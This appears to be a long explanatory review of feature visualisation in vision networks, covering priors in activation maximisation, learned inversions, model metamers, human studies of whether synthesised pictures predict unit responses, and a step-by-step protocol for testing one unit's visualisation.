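Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the large green regions mentioned earlier to the networks, because their prior treats every colour channel equally. That rules out the prior as the source of the green, but the colour could still come from the photograph whose code was inverted. Inverting many photographs with different colours would test this, since green that appears every time is more likely to come from the network.

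A symmetric penalty can still affect the *size* of the regions, because it can make a broad tint prominent even when the unit responds to it only weakly. Suppose a linear unit has a weight of 0.1 on a broad green tint (frequency 0.1) and a weight of 1 on a fine, colourless pattern (frequency 2). With an L2 penalty of 0.01 and a smoothness penalty of 1, the formula from the section on neighbouring pixels gives the tint a strength of 5 and the pattern a strength of 0.25. The tint is 20 times as strong as the pattern in the picture, although the unit is ten times as sensitive to the pattern. Without the smoothness penalty, the tint would have a tenth of the pattern's strength.

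Mahendran and Vedaldi also say that as they gradually remove the prior, random high frequencies take over and make it hard to see anything interpretable. A tint could still be measurable in such a picture. If the static has a standard deviation of 80 grey levels and is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a region of 100×100 pixels reduces it to 0.8 levels. An average green excess of five levels would then be easy to detect, even though no viewer would notice it. One could also test whether the green matters to the code by painting the region grey and measuring how much the code changes.

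Mahendran and Vedaldi's explanation of other colour effects shows why such tests are worth running. Colours were much more saturated in visualisations of VGG-VD-16's convolutional layers than in those of the other networks, but looked "washed out" in visualisations of its class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute both effects to the network's lack of normalisation layers. They may be right, but their explanation fits two opposite outcomes, so neither outcome tests it.

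### An inverse learned from photographs

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, approached the same codes without a hand-designed prior. They trained a second network, a decoder, to predict an ImageNet photograph from its code, with squared pixel error as the loss. The best possible decoder for this loss returns

$$f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \phi_0\,]$$

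which is the average of all natural images that share the code, weighted by how common they are. Blur in the output therefore indicates that the matching photographs differ from each other, provided the decoder has learned its task well.

The decoders recovered colour and the rough position of objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the class scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers were sharper but had completely lost colour and position. Someone who had seen only those regularised reconstructions could have wrongly concluded that the deep layers discard colour.

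(The paper's summary says that colour can be recovered "even from the predicted class probabilities". The decoder actually received the scores before the softmax. The two are nearly equivalent, because the probabilities determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them.)

The decoder was trained on more than a million photographs, so some of what appears in its pictures may come from them. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that this happens when they also inverted three older image descriptors, HOG, SIFT and LBP, which contain no colour because they were computed from greyscale copies of the images. The decoders still produced colour pictures. Sky, sea, grass and trees often had the right colours, people sometimes stayed grey, and occasionally a colour was wrong. On HOG, which records the directions of edges in small cells, the decoder's pixel error was 0.24, compared with 0.63 for Mahendran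 and Vedaldi's method. Some of that improvement may come from correct colours that weren't in the features, so a lower error doesn't mean that the decoder extracted more from them.

In another test, Dosovitskiy and Brox made up codes by drawing each number independently from its usual distribution. The codes for the fully connected layers still gave somewhat realistic pictures. Since these codes didn't come from photographs, the realism must have come from the decoder.

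To see how one can separate the two contributions, suppose a colour value $c$ has mean $m$ and variance 1 among photographs, and the code records it with added noise of variance $s^2$. If both are Gaussian, the best decoder's average output for a given $c$ is

$$\frac{c + s^2 m}{1 + s^2}$$

With $s^2 = 3$, the output is one quarter the true colour $c$ and three quarters the photographic average $m$. These proportions can't be worked out from one correct picture of green grass, because $c$ and $m$ are about the same. Measuring them requires changing $c$ while keeping everything else fixed, and seeing how far the output moves.

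Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this by changing the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and then to blue. The reconstruction changed colour to match, even when it was made from the class scores. A decoder that relied on its training photographs would have drawn the blue apple in a more usual colour. This is good evidence that the scores contain colour information, although the main demonstration uses a single photograph.

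They also found that most of the information was in the small scores. Setting the five largest scores to zero did little harm to the reconstruction, while setting all the others to zero did much more. This is another reason activation maximisation, which raises one class score and leaves the other 999 free, constrains colour and layout so little.

The decoder also provides better evidence for part of the "sketch" claim. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders of the same design, in which AlexNet's weights could change to make reconstruction easier. These recovered almost perfect images from the fifth convolutional layer. Their images from the fully connected layers were also much better than those the decoders recovered from the fixed AlexNet. The size of the layers and the design of the decoder therefore can't explain all the blur. AlexNet's training for classification seems to make it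 discard detail, as Mahendran and Vedaldi thought, though they could not have established this from their sparse pictures alone.

A learned prior raises the same question in activation maximisation. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) discusses how Gabriel Goh used a generator to synthesise images for a Yahoo pornography classifier. The images with the lowest scores showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought the classifier had probably seen such scenes as negative examples. That is plausible, but many harmless images could get a low score, and the generator may have favoured landscapes among them.

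### Controls

Each control below changes only one part of the procedure. An "element" is anything a viewer might want to interpret, such as a colour, a texture or a repeated shape.

| Control | Telling outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same unit, several different priors | The element appears under only one prior | That prior is needed to bring it out |
| Same unit and prior, several random starts | The element appears in only some runs | The unit does not require it |
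| Same prior, different units | The element appears for every unit | It is not specific to the unit |
| Same recipe, untrained network | The element appears there too | The network did not have to learn it |
| Activation compared with the maximum on photographs | The picture scores much lower | The search failed or the prior was too strong |
| Prior removed after convergence | The element fades as the activation rises | The prior was holding it in place |
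| Planted unit with a known preference | The recipe shows something else | The recipe is unreliable for such patterns |

Comparing priors only helps if they have different biases. Dosovitskiy and Brox noticed that their decoders for HOG, SIFT and LBP usually agreed on the colours of a picture. The descriptors contained no colour, so the agreement came from what the decoders had learned from photographs. Similarly, TV and Gaussian blur both suppress fine patterns, so getting a smooth picture with both is little better evidence that the smoothness comes from the network than getting one with either alone.

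Mahendran and Vedaldi visualised HOG-based object detectors both with their own smoothness prior and with HOGgle, an earlier method whose prior is a dictionary learned from natural images. HOGgle gave stronger and straighter edges, for instance along a car's roof, while the smoothness prior brought out finer details such as a bicycle wheel. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that the straight edges come from the dictionary. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, because HOGgle also inverts the detector's positive weights instead of maximising its score.

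Repeating the optimisation from different random starts tests whether a picture depends on the initial noise. For one unit in the 2016 paper, four starts gave four variants of what looks like a vehicle's wheel. The wheel is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the noise, but all four runs used the same prior, so they can't show what the prior contributed.

Changing the unit while keeping the prior fixed is more informative. The early layers of AlexNet have two separate groups of channels. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group alone, one gave mostly coarse colour and the other gave mostly fine changes in brightness. The smoothness penalty was the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the network. By the same reasoning, an element that appears in the pictures for every unit may come from the prior, as with the background colours that Nguyen and colleagues found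 to be nearly the same for every class.

The untrained network should have the same architecture as the trained one, but with random weights. Its activations will be on a different scale, so the activation term again needs dividing by the unit's maximum on photographs. A linear unit with random weights is about equally sensitive to every frequency. Under a smoothness penalty, its picture is a cloud of soft blobs, so soft blobs in a trained unit's picture are not evidence of learning.

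If an element doesn't appear in the untrained network, training probably had something to do with it, but not necessarily the training of this unit. Once the early layers have learned to detect edges and curves, almost any later unit may produce them. Visualising random directions in the trained network is a worthwhile check because these often look interpretable too. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) cite work on heat maps to warn more generally that explanations with priors added for visual appeal have often had little to do with the model or its data.

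Dividing the unit's activation on the generated picture by its maximum activation on photographs can reveal a failed run. A ratio far below 1 means that some ordinary photographs activate the unit much more than the picture does. A ratio above 1 does not confirm a good run, because many different pictures, including static, can produce one.

Removing the prior after convergence takes some care to interpret. Where the search has converged and no pixel is at a hard limit, the gradient of the activation exactly balances the gradient of the penalty:

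$$\nabla a(x^*) = \lambda \nabla R(x^*)$$

The first step without the penalty therefore moves the picture along $\nabla R$. For the $\beta = 2$ smoothness penalty, this sharpens the picture by strengthening each wave already in it in proportion to its squared frequency, $\omega^2$. This happens whatever the network has learned, so only later steps are informative. Static can also build up over a shape without removing it, so it helps to compare blurred copies of the pictures from before and after optimising without the penalty. If a shape disappears as the activation rises, it was probably there because of the prior. A shape that survives under the static is weaker evidence that the prior was not responsible for it.

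Only a planted unit allows a picture to be checked directly against a known answer. Researchers can add a unit with chosen weights to an existing network, or put a known pattern into the training data, as Eitel and colleagues did with their artificial lesions. The planted set should include patterns that the prior suppresses. For example, it might contain 50 units that prefer smooth shapes and 50 that prefer fine texture. If the recipe gives smooth pictures for 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, a smooth picture raises the probability that a unit prefers smooth shapes only from 50 to 60 per cent. These figures apply to real units only as far as the planted ones resemble them, and real units are usually more complicated.

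### Networks that need little or no prior

Engstrom and colleagues changed the network instead of the search. Ordinary training chooses weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small even after the worst possible change of limited size to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

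Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change and $\varepsilon$ for its maximum length. They trained ResNet-50 networks both ways, on ImageNet and on a simpler version with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "crab", and studied the layer just before the class scores.

The inversion test started from one photograph and changed it until its representation matched that of another, with no regulariser. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its representation was close to the target's. With the robust network, the result looked like the target, and this also worked when the search started from noise and for images from outside the training classes. A further test limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. The standard network's representation could get close to the target's within a short distance,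 but the robust network's could not until the limit was far larger than the changes used in training.

Activation maximisation showed the same contrast. In the standard network, maximising a neuron's activation often gave patterns that were meaningless to people or still resembled the starting image. In the robust network, each neuron produced a recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, and the pattern stayed the same when the starting image changed. For two neurons chosen at random, the patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated them most.

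Both networks share an architecture, so the strides and pooling described in the first section cannot be enough to fill a picture with static. Training must matter too. A first-order approximation suggests how:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2$$

Adversarial training penalises every sensitivity to the input, so a sensitivity survives only if it improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty. A smoothness prior applied during the search weakens fine patterns whether or not the network uses them.

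Engstrom and colleagues describe their visualisations as based entirely on the model, without any additional bias. This is fair for the search, but the assumption is now in the training instead. They call robustness a prior in their title, and they trained the networks to ignore changes that people also ignore. The pictures are therefore good evidence about robust networks but not about standard ones, which have different weights and may rely on different patterns. They also show that plain gradient ascent can produce recognisable images with some networks, so the search method alone does not explain the static.

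### Model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how recognisable inversions are without a prior. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network. They made each metamer from noise in 24,000 steps, with no smoothness or range penalty.

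The researchers set criteria for success before the comparison with people. The match had to be better than chance on three measures of agreement, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to assign the metamer and the photograph to the same one of 16 categories. In an online experiment, participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

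For all ten standard vision networks in the first two experiments, human recognition fell with depth and came close to chance at the latest stages. Feather and colleagues also found no reliable pattern in people's mistakes at those stages. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. The experiments thus measured, across many networks, what Mahendran and Vedaldi had remarked about weak regularisation, that an image can match a deep code well while people see almost nothing of the object in it.

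Feather and colleagues then added Mahendran and Vedaldi's two regularisers when generating metamers of a standard AlexNet, with the smoothness weight again rising a hundredfold, in two tenfold steps, from shallow layers to deep ones. (As printed, their range penalty is the 6-norm, not its sixth power, so it rises much less steeply than the original.) Twenty participants recognised the regularised metamers more often than the unregularised ones, but less often than metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet and much less often than photographs.

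This is the most direct evidence of what a hand-designed prior contributes, because the network and the photographs stayed the same. Adding the prior caused the improvement, but the information about the object must have come from the code, as with the flamingo's outline. The penalty leads the search to an image in which people can see that information.

Despite this improvement, regularised metamers tended to match the activations less well. With the largest smoothness weight, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage met the criteria. Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main experiments because priors hide how far a network's matching images can be from anything meaningful to people. That was the right choice for comparing networks with human vision. Metamers made with and without priors are both useful for learning what a code contains, but the regularised ones need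 their matching error reported alongside them.

Reducing resolution without first filtering out fine detail explains part of the static, mainly in the middle of the network. A version of AlexNet that filters before each reduction gave much more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but little improvement at the last ones. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable throughout the deep stages, while training with random changes of the same size did not. However, among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31), so the benefit seems to come from something in the training procedure other than robustness. Even in these networks, metamers from the late stages were harder to recognise than photographs.

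Testing images on other networks could be an easier substitute for testing them on people. Metamers from late stages of a standard ResNet50 were generally unrecognisable to other networks too, and across 219 stages of many networks, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. This supports the kind of test Baust and colleagues ran when they used a second classifier to label their reconstructions.

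The metamer experiments cannot show what share of the images matching a code is unrecognisable, because the search does not sample evenly from those images. Starting the search from noise probably makes noisy results more likely, because Engstrom and colleagues' standard inversions closely resembled the photographs they started from.

### Tuning until the picture looks right

Researchers chose many of the recipes in this field because they liked the pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose their smoothness weights partly by eye, and Yosinski and colleagues picked four settings out of 300 in a similar way. An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that this limits what the pictures can prove. Researchers keep adjusting the program that optimises the pixels to raise an activation until people can understand the results. The finished pictures therefore cannot test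 whether the network has learned features that people can understand, since the researchers would have rejected a method that suggested otherwise.

The essay compares this with a scientist who tries several statistical analyses and publishes the one that gives a significant result. Suppose a recipe reveals nothing about a unit, but its pictures look meaningful 1 per cent of the time by chance. If the 300 attempts are independent, the probability that at least one looks meaningful is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. Settings that have to work for many units at once are much less likely to succeed by luck, so the danger is greatest when someone tunes the recipe for each unit separately.

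Offert calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result. He recommends showing many images instead of one. This would reveal more of the variation, but images made with the same prior would all share its bias.

One reply to this kind of objection, from Mahendran and Vedaldi, is that people use these networks on natural images, so how they behave on anything else is of comparatively little interest. On this view, a prior that excludes static excludes inputs that will never occur, and tuning it until the pictures look natural is a way of studying the network on the inputs that matter.

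The reply is a good answer to the complaint that a regularised picture isn't the unit's true maximum. If that maximum is static that no camera will ever produce, it is little evidence of the unit's role in classifying photographs. The reply is a weaker defence of the pictures themselves, because a fragmented flamingo on a smooth background is also outside the range of natural images. Photographs also contain fine patterns, often faint ones, and according to the essay, nobody has conclusively shown that classifiers don't use them. A prior that removes these patterns could hide something that matters on ordinary images. The reply fails where someone may tamper with the input, because an attacker can supply exactly the images that the prior rules out.

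Despite the objection, the essay accepts the pictures as exploratory research, which can suggest what a unit responds to but needs a separate test to confirm it. A researcher can easily avoid some of the bias by tuning the recipe on one set of units, fixing every setting, then applying it to randomly chosen units and publishing all the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi did part of this in 2016 by showing the first few filters of each layer instead of picking interpretable ones. Some of those pictures suggested objects or parts of objects, but the two researchers found it difficult to give most of them a clear meaning.

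## Testing the picture against responses to photographs

Varying the prior can show where part of a picture came from, but not whether a viewer can learn from the picture what the unit does. A more direct test is whether someone who has studied the picture can predict which photographs activate the unit strongly. This is stricter than asking people whether the picture looks meaningful, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

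### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels in GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose the one they expected to activate the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time. Some trials had no reference images. In the others, the participant also saw nine references that activated the channel strongly and nine from the opposite extreme, which were either synthesised images or other photographs.

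Ten people with experience of convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with synthesised pictures and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images they were close to chance, so the synthesised pictures were useful, though less so than photographs. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

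The gap is larger than it looks because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, a score of $s$ means that they knew it on a fraction $2s - 1$ of the trials, which is 64 per cent for synthesised pictures and 84 per cent for photographs.

In another experiment, 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, judged 80 channels. With the full set of references, they scored 72 per cent for synthesised pictures and 91 per cent for photographs. With only one strongly activating image, they scored about 64 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than non-experts. Scores were slightly higher for channels picked for interpretability than for random ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

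Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, and that seems right. A more serious problem is that participants can succeed at the task without knowing what a channel responds to. If a channel responds to birds, and nearly all its top photographs show a bird on a branch, a participant can choose correctly by looking for branches.

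### Causes and correlates

The main argument for synthesising pictures is that it avoids this mistake. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside those causes.

One of the article's examples shows the argument's value and its limits. A single optimised picture for one GoogLeNet channel contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several pictures together, with an added term that rewards differences between them, measured by which pairs of channels respond at the same positions in each picture. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, so the common element seemed to be fur texture. Dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and even included a spoon with a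 similar texture and colour.

The first picture was misleading, and correcting it took more pictures. The photograph of the spoon is especially good evidence because it has the texture without the dog, which separates the cause of the response from a correlate. Photographs can do this when the collection happens to contain such an exception.

The same method produced several kinds of ball for one channel, and cats, foxes and car bodies for another. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details (the article's example is eyes), so an eye in one of these pictures could come from the unit, the prior or the diversity term.

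### Covering part of a photograph

Knowing what causes a response should help a person predict the effect of removing that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 18 GoogLeNet channels. They made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated a channel, and covered part of each copy with a 90×90-pixel square of uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought had the higher activation, again with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly. The MACO study described earlier used a similar task for class scores.

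Five groups, each with 50 online participants, saw different references. The table also shows how well two simple rules would do without references.

| References or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthesised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised pictures | 66–67% |
| No references | 60% |
| Choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
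| Choose the copy whose square hides the plainer area | 63% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. People given synthesised pictures did no better than those given photographs, and scored only 4 points higher than two rules that ignore the channel. If synthesised pictures gave people a better grasp of causes, this task should have shown it.

The test is fairly coarse, however, because the square covers 16 per cent of the photograph and may often hide a bird's feet and the branch together. Nobody knows what score a person with a perfect understanding of the channel would get, although two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The result is good evidence that viewers gain little causal knowledge from these pictures in practice. It doesn't refute the claim about the search, because a picture can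 contain only causes and still be too hard for people to read.

### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks could have units that are easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks that differed in size, design and training data, including one trained adversarially. For each network and type of reference, at least 63 online participants judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 people per unit.

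With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network, though slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. They scored lower with synthesised pictures in all seven networks tested that way. The researchers left the two vision transformers out of this comparison because they knew of no sound way to synthesise pictures for them. The existing method added so much noise that it amounted to a random search.

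The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had substantially better scores for synthesised pictures than the standard one. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that plain gradient ascent gives recognisable patterns in robust networks. Photographs were still far more helpful.

Participants also rated their confidence. With photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks. With synthesised pictures, this was true for at most two networks, so people could not reliably tell when they had understood a picture.

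Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, which used test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used test photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than almost all the others in the collection. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised pictures.

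Some of that fall is to be expected even if viewers understand both sets of photographs equally well, because the two test photographs are closer together in activation. If activations follow a bell curve, the original test photographs, which ranked about 190th from each end of 1.3 million, are 7.2 standard deviations apart, while photographs at the 99th and 1st percentiles are 4.7 apart. If a viewer also estimates each activation with an error of fixed size, a score of 80 per cent on the easy task would become 71 per cent on the harder one, and 65 per cent would become 60.

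The unit may also respond to different things at medium strength than at high strength. The researchers checked 15 GoogLeNet units and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They take this as a sign that medium and strong photographs activate a unit for similar reasons. That is plausible but not certain, since a unit with one strong preference and many weak ones could also have a smooth distribution.

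### Can these studies blame the prior?

All three studies used pictures based on the 2017 recipe of Fourier coordinates and random transformations, and added the diversity term when they needed several pictures of a unit. None showed people pictures of the same units made with a different hand-designed prior, so we can't tell from the results whether the prior or activation maximisation itself is at fault.

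If dataset examples count as the strongest prior, then a very strong prior beat a moderate one at predicting responses to photographs. But dataset examples differ from synthesised pictures in other ways too. Borowski and colleagues found that the synthesised pictures activated channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Failed searches are therefore unlikely to explain the synthesised pictures' lower scores, but the pictures also show the unit far outside its usual range. Stopping the search early, at the activation of a typical top photograph, gave low-contrast images with hardly any recognisable features.

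The diversity term is another possible cause, particularly in the 2023 study, where the researchers chose its weight separately for each unit. They looked for the largest weight at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph, increasing it tenfold at a time and then narrowing it down in six further steps. This treats different networks fairly, but a large weight can add details unrelated to the unit. The 2023 scores may therefore be lower than the 2017 recipe could achieve with a smaller weight.

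MACO and VITAL did better than older methods in their user studies, which hints that the way a visualisation is made matters. But neither method changed only the hand-designed prior. A clean test would keep the network, units and test photographs the same and change one setting, such as the weight of a smoothness penalty.

### Following pictures and photographs through the layers

A picture can strongly activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this in GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used class scores because we know what those units should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit.

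At each layer, they compared the activations from a class's visualisation with those from photographs of the class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images put the layer's activations in a similar order. They then rescaled it:

$$\frac{s_{\text{picture}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ is the average correlation between the visualisation and photographs of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is that between photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.30 would give a score of 0.1. The score is 1 if the network processes the visualisation like a photograph of its class, and 0 if the visualisation has no more in common with the class than an unrelated photograph does.

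The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Even photographs of different classes share properties that a synthesised picture may lack, such as a natural mixture of plain and detailed areas. A visualisation could contain the right features and still score near 0 because everything around them is unusual. The argument for visualisation also depends on leaving out an object's ordinary surroundings. Still, the low scores also occur in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, and a picture with recognisable cat parts ought to activate those layers much as a photograph of a cat does. The test is therefore good evidence that the pictures produce unusual activations,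 but weaker evidence that they show the wrong features.

The layer test again covers only the 2017 recipe. MACO's better plausibility scores, which also depend on activations in intermediate layers, suggest some of the gap comes from the recipe. Since the layer test needs no participants, a researcher could easily repeat it at several strengths of a prior. But tuning the prior for the highest score would be a mistake, because the highest-scoring picture would be a photograph of the class.

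Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with control over a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What the maximum leaves open

The same paper examines when a visualisation is *guaranteed* to be informative. It treats the unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It also assumes a perfect search, which finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and returns both the images and their activations. It then considers whether any rule can use these to predict $f(x)$ for every other image.

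Without using any pictures, we can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule has a better guarantee if all we know about $f$ is that it comes from a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. With only that knowledge, no rule is even guaranteed to identify correctly whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

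Two linear units with two pixels each show why:

$$f(x) = \frac{32x_1 + x_2}{33}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{x_1 + 32x_2}{33}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are 0 and their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with the first pixel at 1 and the second at 0, $f$ gives 0.97 and $g$ gives 0.03.

A prior such as an L2 penalty can help here. With the penalty, the best image for $f$ has its pixels in the ratio 32 to 1, and the best image for $g$ has them in the ratio 1 to 32, so we can tell from the pictures which unit is which. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes exact maxima without a penalty. However, the penalty helps only because we know that the units are linear. For an unrestricted function, we could change the activation anywhere away from the optimised picture without changing the picture,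 as long as we didn't create a better optimum.

The guarantees hold under much stronger assumptions. If the function is constant, or linear with only one input, its extremes determine it completely. If we know a small enough limit on how fast the activation can change as the image changes, we can at least tell which extreme $f(x)$ is closer to. None of these assumptions describes a typical unit in a vision network.

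The theorem concerns the worst possible function, but the human studies tested real ones, and people who score 82 per cent are obviously learning something from the pictures. Because of the theorem, though, one cannot assume that the pictures will be informative for a new unit without testing it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

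### Pictures for the human visual cortex

Researchers can also test a picture on something other than the network that produced it, such as the human brain, as Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

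Shinkle and Lescroart first showed people film clips and recorded each voxel's response. They also passed the frames through Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. They then used linear regression to model each voxel's response as a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction in the network's activation space, so the usual search can maximise the weighted sum. They ran the search for 2,500 steps in Fourier coordinates with random transformations, much as in the 2017 recipe.

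The pictures for single voxels looked right. Those for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in an early visual area had high-contrast patches in the expected part of the visual field. However, the researchers judged the pictures by eye and already knew what each region was likely to prefer.

The stronger evidence comes from pictures made for whole regions, which people viewed in the scanner. The pictures targeted five regions, including one that prefers faces, one that prefers bodies and one that prefers scenes. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded most to the pictures made for that region. The difference was statistically significant in the face, body and scene regions of one participant, but only in the face region of the other. In a further experiment, four people viewed pictures based on the predicted responses of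 four others. The targeted pictures produced significantly higher responses in the face and body regions and in V3, an early visual area. The scene region also responded more to its targeted pictures, but not significantly.

Measured responses therefore confirmed many, but not all, of the predictions in a small number of people. A pattern that merely exploits a quirk of Inception V3 would be unlikely to activate the right part of a brain, so the pictures must contain something that both the network and the brain respond to. But the experiment compared each picture with pictures for other regions, not with photographs or with pictures made without a prior, so it cannot show that synthesised pictures work better than a good photograph of a face, or how much the prior contributed.

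### Checking one unit

A researcher with a single visualisation can run a small version of these tests. The test set should include photographs with medium activations, because a description that works for the highest-activating photographs may fail for those with slightly lower activations.

1. Before looking at any photographs, write down what the picture suggests the unit responds to and what it should ignore. For the fur channel this might be "short brown fur, with or without a face".
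2. Run a large collection through the network, such as the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and sort them by the unit's activation. Use the same definition of activation as in the search, for example the average over a channel.
3. Pick 40 photographs at random from each of three bands: strong (the top 200), medium (the 85th to 95th percentiles) and weak (the 40th to 60th).
4. Make 20 pairs each of strong with weak, medium with weak, and strong with medium, and shuffle them.
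5. Ask someone who has not seen the activations to study the picture and choose the photograph in each pair that should activate the unit more.
6. Give the same pairs to another person with a picture of a different unit. Their score shows how far general knowledge of photographs is enough.

The weak band is in the middle of the distribution because the photographs at the very bottom may contain something that suppresses the unit. Those are easier to tell from strong photographs, and doing so doesn't show that the viewer can recognise when the preferred feature is simply absent.

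With 20 pairs, a person who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. Someone whose true success rate is 80 per cent will pass about four times in five, but someone whose rate is 65 per cent will pass only about one time in four. A failure on 20 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the picture is uninformative, and borderline results need more pairs.

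| Strong against weak | Medium against weak | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The description holds over much of the unit's range |
| Pass | Fail | It describes only the strongest responses, or medium differences are too subtle to see |
| Fail | Fail | The picture is misleading or hard to read, or the collection lacks what it shows |

The pairs of strong and medium photographs test whether the viewer can also judge *how much* a photograph activates the unit, which is usually harder.

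The wrong predictions are often more informative than the score. A photograph that activates the unit strongly without containing the predicted feature suggests that the unit also responds to something else, as with the channel for cats, foxes and cars. A photograph that contains the feature but activates the unit only weakly suggests that the description leaves out a condition, such as size or colour.

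It also helps to count how often the feature appears in each band. Suppose fur appears in 180 of the 200 photographs that produce a strong response and in 1,000 of the 5,000 that produce a medium one. Fur is much more common in the strong band, but most of the furry photographs in these two bands produce only a medium response, which someone who looked only at the top 200 would not discover.

A researcher can test whether the predicted feature causes the activation by covering it with a square of average colour in some of the photographs that produce strong activation, and measuring how far the activation falls. The researcher then covers an equal area elsewhere in the same photographs. If hiding a bird lowers the activation by 60 per cent and hiding a branch lowers it by 5 per cent, the bird affects the activation far more, even if every photograph in the collection contains both.

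Finally, researchers can use the same pairs to compare priors by making a second picture of the unit, with only the smoothness weight changed, and showing it to new participants. This comparison needs many units and viewers. A consistent difference in scores across them would have to come from the prior.
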